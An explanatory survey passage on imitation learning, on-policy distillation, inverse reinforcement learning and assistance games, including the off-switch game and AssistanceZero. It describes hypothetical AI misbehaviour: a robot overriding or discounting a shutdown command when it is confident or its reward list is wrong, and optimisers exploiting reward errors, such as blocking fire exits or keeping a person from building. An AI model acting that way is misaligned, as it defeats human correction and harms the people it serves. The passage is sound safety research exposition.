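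All the methods in which the learner asks for help depend on it recognising when it needs help. Disagreement among policies only roughly indicates this, because policies trained on the same data can share a mistake. If every network in the ensemble had learned to brake only when the dashboard light came on, they would all output "keep driving" while the light was off, and the learner would not ask for help even when the car should brake.

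### Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator

DAgger's guarantee also assumes that the learner can start again after a failure, and that no step costs more than a fixed maximum. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee without either assumption. They contrast a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car. Their other example is a program that emails a software company's potential clients, because it can't restart a relationship with a real client.

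Their imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that gave her action a high probability gain weight. It then ranks the models by weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 and α = 0.1, the first two models are shortlisted and the third is not, because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1.

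The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it. Suppose the courier robot can go north, east or west, and the two remaining models give these moves probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The minimums are (0.6, 0.1, 0), which add up to 0.7. With the remaining probability of 0.3, the robot asks the demonstrator to choose the move. The robot never chooses west itself, because under one plausible model she would never go west.

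If the first model is correct, the overall probabilities, including the moves she chooses when asked, are (0.81, 0.19, 0). If the second is correct, they are (0.78, 0.13, 0.09). In both cases, no move is more than 1.3 times as likely as it would be if she were always in control. In general, if her true policy is on the shortlist and she is asked with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under that policy.

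The main theorems build on this fact. They assume that the true policy is on the original list, with prior weight w. The probability that it never leaves the shortlist is then at least 1 − α/w, so setting α to a thousandth of w gives 99.9%. Requests for help also become rarer. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ S, where S = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

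The sum covers infinitely many time steps, so it can stay finite only if the probability of asking the teacher tends to shrink. The imitator may never stop asking completely. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but allows it to ask for longer.

The theorem on rare bad events says that anything sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps if she always acts, and q the probability that it happens under the imitator while her true policy stays on the shortlist. An inequality in the proof rearranges to

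q ≤ p · exp[(t²S/q)^(1/3)]

As p approaches zero, q must too, though much more slowly. The exponential factor is needed because the limit on asking holds only on average, and the bad event might occur precisely when the imitator asks for unusually long. The result holds however bad the event is, but it requires that neither the demonstrator's behavior nor the world's response depends on who chose an action. Colleagues who step aside for the human courier but not for the robot would violate this condition.

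Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients make requests in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests.

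The theorems guarantee far less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in the toy problem, although no run could contain more than 32,768 questions. Over a whole run, the inequality for rare events rules nothing out unless p is below about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹). So the guarantee shows what kind of safety the method can offer, but an engineer can't use its numbers to decide whether a robot is safe enough.

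The most general version is also intractable. Its list of candidates contains every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. An ideal computer could run this version, but there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits alone, and the imitator would have to check which of them are candidates and compare those candidates' predictions with the demonstrator's actions.

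A practical system would have to use a handful of neural networks instead, much as EnsembleDAgger does, and this would almost certainly break the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the models. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model will never match a real person exactly. They suggest, but don't prove, that a close approximation may be good enough. If every shortlisted model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a move that the demonstrator would never make, the robot will make that move a fifth of the time without asking her.

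### On-policy distillation for language models

People can't correct every token that a language model writes, but another model can. This teacher model reads the student's text once and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Researchers call this form of online imitation *on-policy distillation*, where "on-policy" means that the student being trained wrote the text.

ImitKD (2020) used the teacher's feedback on text that the student had written, according to the history of the method in *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026). Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced the fully on-policy version in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). They call it generalised knowledge distillation and describe it as imitation with an interactive expert. At each training step, the student writes answers to some prompts with probability λ, and otherwise the answers come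 from a fixed dataset. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's along those answers. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary distillation, and λ = 1 gives the fully on-policy form. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't keep the student's old answers.

The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 million to 800 million. On average, the fully on-policy students gained 2.1 times as much over their starting point as students trained with the usual methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic problems. In summarisation, a student trained on-policy with 5% of the articles, and none of the human summaries, did better than one trained by ordinary distillation on the full dataset. All the students had supervised fine-tuning first, because a teacher can't give useful corrections to a student that writes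 nonsense.

DAgger also helped inspire *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Its method scores each token the student writes by ln π_T − ln π_S, where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave that token. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the score is −2.3. Averaged over the student's choices, the score is the negative of the KL divergence KL(π_S ‖ π_T). According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), scoring only the token that the student chose is the most common form of the method.

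Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger model, which brought it to 60% on a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing. The lower figure leaves out the computing needed to produce the teacher's answers for fine-tuning. The estimates are extrapolated from a trend line, since nobody ran the longer fine-tuning, and they come from a company that sells a tool for this kind of training.

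The "Qwen3 Technical Report" had reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning. From a comparable starting point, RL reached 67.6% on the same problems after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. These hours don't include training the teacher. Distillation can pass on a skill with little compute once some model has it, but it doesn't replace the training that produced the skill.

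A language model may be worse than a human teacher at correcting a student that has already made a mistake. In one example from the report, the student was asked how many ice cubes remain whole in a frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. A driver who sees a kart leaving the track steers back towards the road, but a language model that reads half a mistaken solution may continue it, and its probabilities then teach the student to do the same. In the terms of DAgger's bound, such a teacher doesn't recover from the student's mistakes, so u may be large.

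Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common in the later training of reasoning models and agents. However, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of their research, reports that the token-by-token estimate is "surprisingly brittle" over long outputs.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) separates two versions of the objective. The token-level version compares the student and teacher at each position and ignores how a token affects the rest of the text. The sequence-level version compares whole texts, which makes it a reinforcement learning problem with the teacher's log-probability ratios as the reward. A student might then learn to choose a token because it leads to text on which the two models agree. This involves some planning, but only to reach agreement with the teacher, and a student that can match the teacher exactly does best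 by doing so. Thinking Machines Lab uses reinforcement learning software but scores only the immediate token, so its method stays close to DAgger.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

On-policy distillation normally needs a better model as the teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question, an expert's answer and an instruction to give its own response. The student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A fixed set of demonstrations can thus supply corrections for situations that the demonstrator never reached.

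In a test on facts about natural disasters in 2025 that were new to the model, 89% of the self-distilled model's answers were correct in every detail, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. Self-distillation also did less damage to the model's other abilities. To see whether the teacher alone explained the results, Shenfeld and colleagues trained students on fixed answers from the same teacher in a tool-use task. These students did better than the ordinarily fine-tuned model but worse than the on-policy student, so training on the student's own situations also contributed to the improvement.

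How well self-distillation works depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation beat fine-tuning by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4 points with a 7-billion one, but did worse with a 3-billion one. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as fine-tuning and four times as long. Some student models began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no such text. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between the two methods when a model has only one task to learn, so the more dependable advantage of self-distillation may be that the model forgets less.

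Shenfeld and colleagues also show that their method is equivalent to RL with an implied reward, which is how much more likely an answer becomes once the model has seen the demonstration. They therefore describe it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. But as *iSDFT* (2026) explains, the solution that this training favours at each step is the teacher's own policy. Self-distillation is therefore still narrow imitation in terms of what it learns. Its teacher is unusual because it has to work out the intent behind the expert's answer before it can indicate how it would continue a different one.

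### Harm during training, and the demands on human attention

Online imitation prepares a learner for the situations its own mistakes create, and it can also expose false cues. A car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on will soon approach a junction with the light off, and the supervisor's instruction to brake will contradict what the network had learned. However, this helps only with situations that arise before the teaching stops. If someone installs a fire door after the last round, a robot trained with DAgger is no better prepared for it than one trained by behavioural cloning. A learner that can still ask the supervisor is safer, provided it recognises the door as unfamiliar.

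Online imitation requires the learner to act while it is still poor at the task. DAgger's first policies make the most mistakes, and its bound applies only to the best policy at the end, not to the harm done during training. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle, but a real car would need a simulator, a closed road or a driver ready to take over. Each time the driver prevents a mistake, the learner doesn't see what would have followed. Cohen and colleagues address early mistakes more directly. Their imitator queries the teacher often while its models disagree, and the guarantee covers every step, including the early ones. Language models can make most of their mistakes in drafts that nobody uses, but a model that sends real emails during training has the same problem as the car.

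Online imitation also needs much more human attention than cloning. The kart's expert had to provide about 15,000 steering angles for one track. A learner that asks for help saves most of this work, but a supervisor still has to be available, and the formula for her burden treats the time she needs to take over as fixed. She may need longer to understand the situation if she hears from the robot once a week than if she has just been watching it. The cautious imitator's guarantee assumes that she always answers before the next action, but a moving car can't wait for her. Using a model as the teacher removes the burden, but then nobody checks the corrections, and the student learns the teacher's faults along with its skills. Thinking Machines Lab call their training score "unhackable" because a student can't score well without writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability, though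 how reassuring this is depends on how far the teacher can be trusted.

Once trained, the system behaves like a good clone and likewise has no score to maximize. As it becomes more capable, it should query its demonstrator less often. But fewer queries also give the demonstrator fewer chances to notice its mistakes, so the engineers need to know whether the queries stopped because the system learned what she would do or only because its models came to agree with one another.

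## Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what the demonstrator wanted

A robot trained by behavioral cloning, or by DAgger with the human courier's corrections, learns that she goes round the carpet but not why. She may dislike carpet, want coffee or be following a habit. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reason from her choices.

### What a reward function offers

A reward function can describe behaviour far more briefly than a policy can. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. A policy for reaching one address needs an instruction for every segment, and each new address needs a new policy. Their reward function had weights for 22 features of a route, such as miles of interstate road and the number of hard left turns, plus a fixed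 penalty per segment. They assumed that a driver weighs these features the same way whatever the destination, so the same weights covered every trip.

A reward function can also carry over to new surroundings, as when the courier robot chooses a new route because the carpet has moved. Long trips become easier too, because a planning program combines many small decisions into a coherent route, so the robot doesn't have to copy each one correctly. But the planner needs a map, a simulator or trials in the real building. Without any of these, the exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply to IRL.

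Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) criticize IRL in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, but they give two more reasons to learn a reward. A system can pursue a person's goal better than she does, and people can interpret a reward function more easily than a policy. In the taxi model, for example, each extra road segment counts against a route as much as 1.4 seconds of driving. A transport engineer can judge whether that figure is plausible, but a cloned network has no such figure to check.

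### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the basic problem. The learner knows which situations and actions are possible, where each action leads, and what the demonstrator does. It assumes that her actions are always optimal and has to find the reward functions for which that is true.

Let R be a list of rewards, one for each situation, and let γ be the discount factor, as in the occupancy measure. Let P_π be a table of the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one when she follows her policy, and P_a the same table for a robot that takes action a everywhere. The value V of each situation is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal if no other action leads to a better future, so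 P_πV must be at least as large as P_aV in every situation. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition this way. Substituting for V gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Many reward functions satisfy this condition, including R = 0. If nothing matters to the courier, every route is equally good, including the one she takes. Ng and Russell therefore chose a reward function that satisfies the condition and makes her actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes R = 0 but can exaggerate her preferences. If each step loses her 1 point and each carpet tile a further c points, the route round the carpet beats the direct one by 2c − 2 points. The margin grows with c, so the rule selects the largest carpet penalty that the engineers allow, although nothing she did suggests that she dislikes carpet that strongly.

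The condition also doesn't allow for mistakes. If she crosses the carpet on one trip in ten, the two routes must have exactly equal reward, because a perfect optimiser would never take the worse one. That gives c = 1, which doesn't explain why she goes round nine times as often as she crosses.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the demonstrator takes better routes more often, but not always. If f(ζ) lists how often route ζ includes each feature, and θ gives the features' weights, the probability of the route is

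P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here θ · f(ζ) is the route's total reward, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, or about 2.7. Of all distributions whose average feature counts match those of the demonstrator's trips, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those the averages require.

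Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded routes as probable as possible. At each step, the program compares the demonstrator's average feature counts with the counts that the model predicts, and changes each weight in proportion to the difference. If she crosses less carpet than the model predicts, the carpet weight falls. Training stops when the counts match. Listing every route would take too long, so the program works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each segment. These calculations are exact when each action has only one possible result. When chance affects the result, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes this randomness has little influence on the demonstrator's choices.

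The maximum-entropy model applies its randomness to whole routes, so equally good routes are equally likely. If a driver can choose among three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn, the model gives each a probability of one third. A model that applies randomness at each junction would give the two routes that share a turn 25% each and the other route 50%, as if the driver preferred it.

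The taxi study used over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 drivers. The model trained on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. Its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers covered. The junction-by-junction model matched 77.3%, and a program that assumed drivers take the fastest route matched 72.4%. Speed alone therefore accounted for most of the drivers' choices, and the learned weights improved the predictions by about 6 points. The test measured how well the weights predict drivers' routes, but not whether passengers would like the routes of a car that optimised those weights.

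### Two rewards for the same trips

Suppose the human courier now goes round the carpet on 90% of her trips and takes the direct route on the rest. The direct route has 8 steps and 2 carpet tiles, and a carpet tile also counts as a step. The other route has 10 steps and no carpet. If w_s is the weight of a step and w_c the weight of a carpet tile, the route round the carpet scores 2(w_s − w_c) points more than the direct one. For the model to give it a probability of 0.9, the difference must be ln(0.9/0.1), which is 2.20. So

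w_s − w_c = 1.10

The recordings give one equation for two unknown weights. Both (−1, −2.10) and (0, −1.10) satisfy it. The first pair describes someone who dislikes both walking and carpet, and the second describes someone who dislikes carpet but doesn't mind how far she walks. More recordings of the same two routes would measure the 90% more precisely, but they could not distinguish the two pairs.

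The difference appears when the carpet-free route changes length. Each entry below is the probability that the courier avoids the carpet, and the direct route is the same in every row.

| Carpet-free route | Weights (−1, −2.10) | Weights (0, −1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, as in the recordings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12 steps | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 20 steps | 0.0004 | 0.90 |

With 20 steps, the first pair predicts that she will almost always cross the carpet, and the second that she will almost always go round it. A robot that maximises the inferred reward would make the more likely choice every time, crossing with the first pair and going round with the second.

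Watching her in a second corridor can settle the question. If she avoids the carpet half the time when avoiding it takes 12 steps, then 4w_s = 2w_c, and the two equations give weights of about (−1.10, −2.20). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for demonstrators who choose with this kind of randomness. Observing a demonstrator with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant.

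The result requires the demonstrator to follow the assumed model, and in practice the list of features must also be complete. If she goes the long way for coffee and nobody has listed coffee as a feature, training will attribute the detour to a dislike of carpet, and the robot will avoid carpet in buildings where she would happily walk on it. If she never slipped and avoided the carpet on every trip, increasing the difference between the weights would always make the recordings more probable, so no finite weights would fit best.

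### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Any method that infers wants from actions needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Some errors in this assumption are harmless. Suppose a person takes a route with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The recordings determine only the product of β and the reward weights, so a learner that assumes twice the true β will infer weights half the true size. Halving every weight leaves the order of the routes unchanged, so the robot still picks the same route.

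Wrong assumptions about what the person knows can change which option IRL infers she prefers. Suppose the courier doesn't mind carpet and loses 1 point for each step. Under the model, she takes the longer route on about 12% of trips when she thinks of both routes. If she forgets the direct route on 89% of trips, she will take the longer one on 90% of trips overall. IRL that assumes she always considers both routes will wrongly infer that she strongly dislikes carpet.

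Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, collect similar cases. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes he has full knowledge infers that he wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, the program may infer that she enjoys resetting them. Recorded behaviour is plentiful, but video and history books don't come divided into situations and actions. If a video shows a pilot hitting back by reflex when someone attacks him, the program that labels it has to determine whether the blow was an action that reveals his values. It can't determine this from the video, which doesn't show the mental process behind the blow.

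They also simulated IRL on a person, Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last. One model assumed that she acted optimally apart from random mistakes. After she had put the task off for six days, it gave a very high probability that the task mattered less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the model attributed the whole sequence to a high rate of mistakes, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate effort, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care. Both models received the same observations, so the first model's high probability came from its assumption about her.

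A model that predicts behaviour accurately can still make such errors. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, a model in which he enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model that correctly identifies his goal but is slightly wrong about how he pursues it may predict less accurately. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how wrong the assumed link between reward and behaviour can be before the inferred reward is wrong in a way that matters.

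### Why simplicity doesn't identify the right reward

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't separate a person's biases from her reward function. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) equals her policy π. For any reward function, some planner fits, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward function is.

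Three pairs of planner and reward explain a courier who always avoids the carpet. In the first, she plans well and dislikes carpet. In the second, she wants nothing and is following a habit. In the third, she loves carpet but always picks the worst route by her own standards. The first and third pairs make the same predictions in every building, because reversing both the planner and the reward cancels out. If −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R). The second corridor, which settled the weights of walking and carpet, therefore can't distinguish these two pairs.

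A policy's *regret* is the gap between its score and the best achievable score. If the robot assumes nothing about the demonstrator's planner, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives that policy at least half the worst possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not solve the problem either. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only a few extra lines to produce the policy π, by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more to turn π into a degenerate pair, such as "she wants nothing and always does π". The degenerate pair is therefore never much more complicated than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both signs in a pair also makes its program only slightly longer.

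A realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such an account is longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with evidence from psychology rather than a proof. Their theorem about degenerate pairs also assumes a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly.

They conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that the learner can't get from observation. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone wanted and where she went wrong. Engineers can add one by telling the robot that the courier usually tries to get what she wants. They can also ask her whether she minds carpet, but the robot must then assume that her answer is honest and well informed. In a corridor, such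 assumptions are enough to rule out the possibility that she loves carpet but always chooses badly. For a system that has to infer what people want from medicine or government, small differences between reasonable assumptions could lead to very different policies.

### Rewards that fit the recordings and miss the task

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a more practical version of the problem, in which the reward that best explains the demonstrations ranks bad policies above good ones. They define a task by its set of acceptable policies. A reward function is *task-aligned* if it scores every acceptable policy higher than every unacceptable one. For the courier robot, arriving a little late might be acceptable and blocking a fire exit unacceptable. A reward that counts only steps and carpet fits her recordings but gives a higher score to a robot that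 blocks the exit to save a step.

PAGAR keeps every reward function that fits the demonstrations well enough, rather than only the best-fitting one. It trains a policy to minimize its worst-case regret over this set. In each round, PAGAR searches for a reward function under which the policy does much worse than a second policy trained on that reward, then trains the first policy to close the gap.

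If the carpet-free route takes 20 steps, going round scores 7.8 points less than crossing under the weights (−1, −2.10), but 2.2 points more under (0, −1.10). A robot that must always make the same choice minimizes its worst-case regret by crossing. If it can choose at random, it should go round on 22% of trips, which limits its expected regret to about 1.7 points under either reward. This hedge is sensible only if a point means the same under both rewards, which the recordings can't establish.

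In simulated mazes, PAGAR needed less practice to learn good policies than the adversarial imitation methods it built on, whether it had ten demonstrations or one. It also outperformed them when the demonstrations came from one maze and the policy had to learn in others with different layouts. The gains varied on simulated walking robots that learned from stored data. Over four runs, one robot's average score rose from 80.8 to 92.9, while another's stayed at 108.4.

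PAGAR's guarantees require, among other conditions, that the set of candidate rewards contains a task-aligned one. If none of the candidates includes keeping fire exits clear, hedging between them won't keep the exits clear. Zhou and Li adjust the threshold for a good enough fit according to how well the resulting policy works, so someone has to be able to recognise good work when the demonstrations alone don't define it.

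### Uncertainty as a safeguard

The best-known safety argument for IRL starts from the robot's uncertainty about the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is at the start. The robot has reason to watch her, ask questions and accept corrections, because it can learn more about the reward from each of these. She has reason to teach the robot, so she might walk an unusually wide circle round the carpet to make her meaning clear, whereas the learner in ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as though nobody were learning from her. Later work calls such games *assistance games*.

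*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the plan's value to her, which she knows and the robot doesn't. Acting gives the robot an expected value of E[U], and switching off gives 0. If she always decides correctly, waiting gives E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as high as either.

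Suppose the courier robot considers taking a short cut through a meeting room. It estimates a 0.7 probability that its user would welcome this, which would gain 10 points, and a 0.3 probability that she would hate it, which would lose 20. The expected value of acting immediately is 7 − 6 = 1 point. The expected value of waiting for her decision is 7 points, because she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. A robot whose only goal is to maximise her reward therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

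The size of this incentive depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable it thinks she is. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e points, and the robot prefers to wait as long as she errs less than 46% of the time. If the robot then learns more and becomes 99% sure that she would welcome the short cut, acting is worth 9.7 points and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot prefers to act without her permission if her error rate is above 2%. In this calculation, learning makes the robot more useful but also gives it less reason to wait for her.

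This is not a fault if the robot's confidence is justified, because overruling her would then serve her interests. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) objects that the confidence may come from the programmers' mistake. A robot in this framework accepts shutdown because it treats the command as information about the reward. If the programmers left the true reward out of the robot's list of possible rewards, the command may carry no information that the robot can use.

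Suppose every reward on the courier robot's list concerns steps and carpet, and the person presses the switch because the robot is about to block a fire exit. No reward on the list can explain why she pressed it, so the robot concludes that she did so by mistake. The robot may be confident in this wrong conclusion and uncertain only about carpet. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command even if much of their design is faulty, such as systems that obey as long as one small, carefully checked component works. The off-switch argument still gives a good reason to build uncertainty into a system, but that uncertainty can't replace a switch that works when the robot's beliefs about people are mistaken.

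### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers had tested assistance games only on very small problems, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it, while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The space holds 1,100 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for a correct block and lose 1 for a wrong one.

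Standard reinforcement learning did badly because the assistant had to guess the plan and learn how to act on its guesses at the same time. Its early guesses were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two problems. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place, predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant, and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. A search program then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search selected.

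The assistant practised with a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose a model of human behaviour, and they compared eight. Models trained only to maximise reward built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. Models cloned from 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. After ten minutes, the best of them had completed 41% of a house, compared with 80% for real people. A third type, which used a clone to guide a search for reward, completed about 75%. Assistants trained with this third type worked best, and those trained with the pure reward maximisers worked worst. These measurements support Steinhardt and Evans's warning. The best assistant therefore relied on behavioural cloning for its model of the person.

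With the best model of a person, the trained assistant, AssistanceZero, built about 26% of each house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant fine-tuned to copy a human expert built about 3%. Sixteen real people also built houses with each kind of help. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. When someone broke a block that AssistanceZero had placed too high, AssistanceZero often removed the other blocks at that height.

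These numbers make the comparison with imitation look more decisive than it is, because the expert had demonstrated assistance in only nine sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise as long as the engineers wanted. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of the safety problem, the case Carey worries about, in which someone wants something that the assistant's designers failed to imagine. During training, the program received the true plan of each house after the fact, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

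Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, one language model would simulate the user, and another would judge whether the user's task succeeded. This is still a proposal, and both models could be wrong about real users. Designing learning algorithms that provably play assistance games optimally also remains an open problem, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026).

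### An optimiser looks for the errors in its reward

Faced with a 20-step detour that no demonstration covered, a clone may act arbitrarily, whereas a robot with a wrong reward will act coherently but wrongly every time. The robot's confidence doesn't reveal the error, because both pairs of carpet weights fit the recordings perfectly.

Training can be safe if the engineers have a good map or simulator. The taxi model never drove a car, and AssistanceZero's simulator ran about a hundred times as fast as Minecraft. Without a good map or simulator, the robot has to learn by trial and error, and the reward it inferred may not discourage dangerous actions, because careful demonstrators rarely show what they are avoiding. AssistanceZero's developers had a milder problem when they once tried scoring the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this could teach an assistant to stop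 the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

The central danger in using an inferred reward is that maximising it selects for errors in it. Suppose a robot can choose among 10 routes that are equally good for the person, and the inferred score of each is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. A route picked without looking at the scores has an error of zero on average. The robot picks the route with the highest score, which is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, or about 3.2 points if there are 1,000 routes. This happens because a high score is partly a sign of a large error in the route's favour.

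Real errors are usually less tidy and can be much larger. If the reward omits fire exits, it overrates every route that saves a step by blocking one, and a thorough search will find such routes even if they are rare. Zhou and Li list this kind of exploitation among the known results of misaligned inferred rewards. A clone of a careful courier isn't trained to search for such routes. Keeping several candidate rewards, as PAGAR does, or asking before unusual actions, as an assistance-game robot may, reduces the danger when the candidates disagree about the overrated route. If they all omit the same thing, they will all overrate the same route.

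A more capable IRL system can model people's habits and biases more accurately, although it still needs assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour. But if engineers only double the robot's planning time, without collecting new evidence about what the person wants, the inferred reward stays just as wrong and the robot gets better at exploiting the errors in it.

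## Whether inverse reinforcement learning counts as imitation

An inferred reward is most dangerous when a robot keeps maximising it after the demonstrations stop correcting it. Many IRL methods avoid this because they use a reward during training to bring the learner's behaviour closer to the demonstrator's, then stop when the two match. These methods are hard to tell apart from narrow imitation, even though they contain a reward function and a reinforcement learning program.

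### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from highway driving. They could drive competently, they write, but could not specify how a good driver trades off following distance, speed and choice of lane. They therefore assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of situation s and w lists their unknown weights. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature on an average trip:

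μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The policy's expected reward is w · μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its expected reward is within ε of hers for any weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Nobody has to know the weights. The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Choose any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
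3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use RL to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, an engineer can inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the robot can pick one at random before each trip, with probabilities that bring its average features within ε of the demonstrator's.

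Suppose the human courier takes a carpet-free route of 10 steps on 90% of her trips, and a direct route of 8 steps and 2 carpet tiles on the rest. With no discounting, she averages 9.8 steps and 0.2 carpet tiles. If the robot's first policy is always to take the direct route, she averages 1.8 more steps than the robot and 1.8 fewer tiles. The weights that best separate her from the robot are +0.71 for a step and −0.71 for a tile. If those are the only two routes, the best policy for these weights is always to take the carpet-free one. She now can't score higher than both policies under any weights, so the algorithm stops. A robot that takes the carpet-free route on 90% of its trips and the direct route on the rest matches her averages exactly.

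The match is perfect, but the reward is absurd because it gives the robot points for every extra step. This does no harm here, since the reward was used only to produce a second policy to mix with the first. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward, and their guarantee depends only on matching the features.

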